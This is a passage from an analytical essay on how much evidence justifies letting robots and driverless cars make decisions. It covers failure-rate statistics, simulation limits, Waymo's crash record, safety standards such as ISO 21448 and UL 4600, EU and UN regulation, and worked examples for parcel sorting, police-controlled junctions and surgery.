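Few situations are new in every part, however. A driver who had never seen a traffic break would still know what a patrol car is. But skill in the familiar parts may not extend to the combination. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. It therefore makes more sense to trust a robot with particular tasks than to trust or distrust the whole machine.

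Kahneman and Klein also cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Rules tend to do better when cues are weak, because they use the cues consistently, and when cues are very strong, because people's attention sometimes lapses. But using a rule requires a body of similar cases and little chance that conditions will change, and they want people to keep supervising it. The review therefore supports using robots for routine work, but it doesn't help decide whether to trust them in one-off situations.

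### How many encounters are enough?

Feedback also lets outsiders measure how reliable a robot is. Suppose it fails with probability *p* each time it meets a certain kind of situation, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

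To show with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate in one kind of situation is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. If the situation has occurred only once and the robot succeeded, the upper limit on its failure rate is 95%, so engineers learn almost nothing from the success.

Large fleets accumulate cases much faster than single robots. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars met one police-controlled junction a month, the fleet would reach 30,000 such cases in under seven months. A single household robot that met a child near a hot pan once a day would need 82 years to reach the same number.

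Real encounters are rarely independent. Suppose the 30,000 consist of 100 at each of 300 junctions, and the outcomes at any one junction have a correlation of 0.2. They then carry about as much information as

30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 1,440

independent encounters, and the upper limit rises to about 1 in 480.

How engineers define the kind of situation also matters. If a lorry hides the officer in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, the 30,000 include only 30 such cases. Even if the car handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate for hidden officers could still be almost 10%. The overall figure would be correct, but engineers would have little reason to trust the car when a lorry hides the officer.

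Finally, the software keeps changing. Koopman points out that if Waymo's school-bus failures were new in the autumn of 2025, the safe miles before them came from different software and did not predict them. In its recall filing, Waymo attributes the failures to a release that August, so this seems to be what happened. Strictly, the count of safe miles should restart with every release. Engineers can reasonably argue that earlier miles still count because most of the software is unchanged, but that was presumably true of the August release too.

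### What simulation can add

Simulation eases several of these problems. Engineers can replay every recorded encounter after each software change, vary the position of the lorry a thousand times, and test situations that would be too dangerous to stage. The limit is what the simulator leaves out. If *u* is the share of real encounters that it omits or misrepresents, then in the worst case

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + u.

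If a robot completes a million simulated encounters without a failure, its failure rate in simulation is below about 3 in a million. But if the simulator doesn't cover the kind of situation found in 1 of every 1,000 real encounters, the real failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, and another billion simulated encounters wouldn't lower that limit.

To show that *u* is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 real scenes, all of which the simulator represents well. This is the same number as before, but the scenes are much easier to get because human drivers can record them with cameras on their cars, without an unproven robot having to act in them first. It is harder to judge whether a simulated officer moves realistically enough. In the tests of Gemini robots in generated video, the simulator ranked conditions well but got the success rates wrong.

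Deaths are too rare to measure on the road, so Waymo has used simulation to study them. Waymo says it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars avoid deadly human mistakes, but it can't reveal deadly mistakes that only a machine would make, because people were driving in all the original crashes.

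Even basic tests are missing for learned robots outside the car industry. Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at the robot company Figure, notes in *We know how to build smarter robots* that anyone can buy a humanoid for $14,000 with no standard test protocol behind it. Kolhar recommends large-scale simulation and formal limits on what a robot may do. Such limits are attractive because some hold in situations nobody imagined. For example, a cap on gripping force works whether the gripper holds a cup or a hand. But a rule such as "Never pass a police road block" works only if the robot recognises the road block.

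### The crash record

The largest body of evidence for delegation is Waymo's crash record. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares them with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
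| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human rates come from police reports and official mileage. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human rate for all injuries because people don't report about a third of injury crashes. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

The 95% reduction corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, Waymo may have been lucky, but even if the expected number was nearly nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

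An outside study supports this. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless technology from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified or possibly qualified. They also compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which carried out the study, summarises the results in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. The mileage figures came from Waymo, the only company that publishes its own.

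The institute's researchers acknowledged two of the objections critics raise to these comparisons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The comparisons leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' reported crashes happen, and the cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo answers the second objection by pointing to airbags, which inflate whether or not anybody is inside. The reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats probably explain little of the latter. The first objection stands, and California has since restricted the cars on freeways.

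The average human driver may also be too low a standard. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that the average human driver has an older car with fewer safety features, and that the average includes drunk drivers. A new car with automatic emergency braking could look safer than average even if its computer drove worse than a person would in the same car. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

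Driverless cars still haven't driven enough miles to compare deaths. In the United States, 1.19 people died per 100 million miles in 2024 (Defant, 2026, *Driverless Cars and Human Error*). By the 3/n rule, 271.3 million miles without any deaths would put the upper limit on the death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the national figure. That figure also includes rural roads and freeways, so it isn't a fair standard for city streets.

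A low average crash rate is weak evidence that a car handles unfamiliar situations well, mainly because those situations contribute so little to the average. Waymo argues that its crash rates would not be so low if its cars couldn't handle the challenges that people meet over a lifetime. This is convincing for common challenges, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. But suppose 2% of serious human crashes happen in odd situations, and a self-driving car prevents 97% of the ordinary crashes but triples the odd ones. Its total would be 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 3 ≈ 0.09 of the human rate, a 91% reduction, even though it was three times as dangerous as a person in odd situations.

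### Does a better average excuse a known fault?

Some people think a robot should be judged by its average performance. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people's belief that they drive better than average is slowing a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Defant treats the human driver as the control group, so the test is whether machines do better, and with 39,254 road deaths in 2024, that standard is low. On this view, keeping a safer machine off the road because it makes strange mistakes means choosing more deaths over fewer, and the people who die in ordinary crashes matter just as much as those killed by the machine's mistakes.

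Koopman and Widen accept that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers on average, but argue that this is not enough. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Most people would reject it because it moves the danger onto a vulnerable group. They add that courts judge each act separately. Somebody who has saved a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they want the same standard for a computer that runs a red light. Finally, because every car runs the same software, one bad update could cause many severe crashes before the company withdrew it, and a good record on past miles would not predict those crashes.

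In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that after each serious crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, and will give the company no credit for crashes that never happened. Koopman may well be right about what people will accept, but people may be wrong about what they should accept.

The duty to fix known faults is a stronger argument. According to Koopman, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. The average gives that decision some support, though it looks callous. Suppose Waymo's cars drive 200,000 miles a month during those hours, and human drivers would drive all those miles instead. At the rates in the table, stopping the cars would add about 0.04 serious crashes a month. If it also prevented five illegal passes a month, it would reduce serious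 injuries overall only if more than 0.8% of illegal passes seriously injured somebody. At that rate, the roughly 39 million illegal passes in the United States each year would seriously injure over 300,000 people, which plainly doesn't happen.

So a complete stoppage is hard to defend by counting injuries alone. But Koopman mentions less drastic options that Waymo had, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the apps that track school buses to keep the cars away from them. A detour of a few streets shifts almost no miles to human drivers, so it would reduce the danger to children without increasing it for anybody else. The detour is then justified both by counting injuries and by the duty to fix known faults.

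Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* objects that nobody has explained how to define "reasonable" driving for a machine before something goes wrong, since two professional drivers may behave quite differently near a school. This is a real problem for open-ended situations but much less of one for known faults, because rules such as the one about stopped school buses are already written down.

The average is a good reason to let these cars drive on the city streets where the data was collected. It doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place when an easy remedy exists, and it is weak evidence about roads or situations that barely appear in the data. A regulator can therefore allow the cars in general but close one kind of road to them.

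### Safety standards for the unforeseen

Engineers have written standards for machines that do harm although nothing has broken. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles from 2022, covers "the safety of the intended functionality". It applies when a car's sensors and computers work as designed and the design is inadequate for the situation. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

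| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Area 3 contains the hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified. Engineers search for them through analysis, simulation and road tests. When they find one, such as an officer disappearing behind a lorry, it moves to area 2. They then improve the software or restrict where the car drives until the scenario is no longer unreasonably dangerous. Area 3 never becomes empty, so the company has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small.

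It may seem impossible to measure what nobody has seen, but there is a way to estimate part of it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out that the chance of the next observation being of an entirely new type is roughly

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

If engineers sort 30,000 recorded junctions into types and 60 types occur only once, about 1 in 500 future junctions will be of a new type. This estimate doesn't measure how many of those new junctions will be dangerous. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, and it holds only if next year's roads resemble last year's.

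UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. A company might claim that its car is safe at police-controlled junctions because it recognises officers, remembers their instructions and moves only when they release it. The company needs evidence for each claim. The standard also lists many hazards to consider and requires companies to keep measuring whether their claims hold. If cars move off before officers release them, the argument has failed and the company must revise it, even if nobody has been hurt.

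This suits unforeseen situations better than a fixed test, because surprises count as evidence against the argument. Kolhar describes how an older scoring method can go wrong by multiplying ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A rare catastrophe (10 × 1 × 1) then gets the same score as a trivial fault that is hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10).

But the quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. Waymo bases its releases on a safety case, and the school-bus fault still reached the road. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, so it is unsurprising that he thinks well of such standards. He and Widen find it remarkable that US law has never required carmakers to follow their own industry's safety standards.

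### What the law requires

The United Nations has now built the safety case into its vehicle rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. It should take effect in early 2027, since UN regulations usually do so at least six months after adoption. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It binds companies only once a country writes it into its own law.

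Neither text sets one level of performance that a car must reach. According to a meeting report on the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass-or-fail tests. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* explains that the evidence must come from credible methods, including simulation, track tests and real-road tests. This flexibility makes sense for hazards that nobody can list, but it leaves a great deal to the judgement of the officials who review the safety case. The motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

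In California, a company needs a permit from the DMV to test or deploy driverless cars, and the department can change a permit without revoking it. According to Potter, the freeway restriction on Waymo is such a change. It lasts until Waymo shows that its remedy works, which rightly puts the burden of proof on the company. Changing permits also lets the state delegate one kind of driving at a time. But the power is mostly reactive, since the department acted only after repeated incidents.

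Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send a company a formal notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule. Koopman suggests a system like the points on a human driver's licence, in which repeated dangerous violations would automatically take the cars out of service or bar them from driving in certain conditions. The notices could be used to count these violations.

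Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every decision, and the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the context and the machine's autonomy. A robot can therefore make most decisions alone and still comply if someone has a realistic chance to intervene, which a stop button doesn't provide when the person has 1.2 seconds to press it.

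Article 14 does not apply directly to most cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle-approval laws. It also does not yet bind the makers of other regulated products that use AI as a safety component. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for such AI, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028. The negotiations that followed also dealt with how far the Act should cover machinery.

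The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and covers most industrial robots, though not ordinary road vehicles. A machine with some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. The limit on task and space works well for a robot arm behind a fence but is harder to apply to a household robot, whose defined task may be as broad as "tidy up".

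### Three tasks compared

Chow's rule for when a robot should ask can also show how much evidence delegation needs. As before, *q* is the human's chance of error, *c* the cost of asking and *C* the cost of a mistake. The robot's true error rate is uncertain, so a careful company would use its upper limit, which is 3/n after *n* encounters without a failure. Delegation is then justified on average when

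3 / n < q + c / C, or n > 3 / (q + c / C).

In the formula, *C* is smaller when people can undo a mistake, *c* is larger when there is little time to wait, *q* measures how good the human alternative is, and *n* is the amount of evidence. The figures below are invented, except for the rate at which surgeons injure the bile duct, which is very roughly 4 in every 1,000 gallbladder removals.

| | Sorting a parcel | Police-controlled junction | Cutting step in surgery |
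|---|---|---|---|
| Human error (q) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Cost of asking / cost of a mistake (c/C) | 10% | 0.01% | Near zero |
| Flawless encounters needed | 27 | About 2,700 | 750 |

In a parcel depot, it is justified to leave the judgement to the robot for most parcels, including most that look like nothing in the training data. A parcel on the wrong lorry is delayed by a day, and somebody can send it back. The robot can also safely decline to sort anything strange by pushing it into a side lane for a person to examine later. A busy depot handles 27 parcels in a minute or so and 30,000 within a day or two, so it can soon demand a far better record than the break-even figure. The exceptions are parcels that leak, smoke or might contain something alive, because mishandling them could do more harm than a delay. The robot should stop the belt at any sign of these.

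**Driving through a police-controlled junction.** The car can decide to wait even when its evidence is weak, because waiting is easy to undo and usually does little harm. Driving into the junction may be impossible to undo, and the public evidence is far too weak to justify leaving that decision to the car. The gesture recogniser in the earlier section was wrong about 3% of the time even in controlled tests, nearly thirty times the 0.11% that these figures would allow. A car that watches several repetitions of a gesture should do better, but no company publishes how often its cars obey officers correctly.

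A remote agent may also misread the same image, as the Austin case suggests, and the 0.1% in the table could be far too low. The officer at the junction is a much better source, because the officer decides what the right answer is. It is therefore reasonable to let the car wait on its own, but to let it go on its own only when a standard signal is clear and the road is empty. In other cases it should hold its position and put a person in touch with the officer. If an ambulance is behind the car, it should do this within seconds, because waiting would delay the ambulance.

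If a company could show several thousand varied encounters without a failure, including some with hidden officers and improvised signals, the case for letting the car handle the whole junction would be strong.

**Finishing a surgical step.** Nobody can undo a cut through the wrong duct. A surgeon is also a much better alternative to the robot than a remote agent is to a self-driving car. Surgeons work with fairly stable cues, get feedback from each operation, and are already at the table, so asking one takes a few seconds. The evidence for the SRT-H robot is only eight successes outside the body. Even 750 flawless operations would show only that it was probably no worse than surgeons at avoiding one kind of injury. For now, a surgeon should approve each irreversible step before it begins.

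The balance can change once the step is under way. Suppose a surgeon is operating from another city and the connection fails while the robot is closing a clip on a bleeding vessel. The only person who could take over is a nurse at the bedside, if there is one, and the patient loses more blood with every second of waiting. Letting the robot finish may then be the safest choice, even if its record would never justify letting it start. The surgeon should decide this before the operation, separately for each step. The robot might have permission to finish closing a clip if the connection fails, but not to make the next cut.
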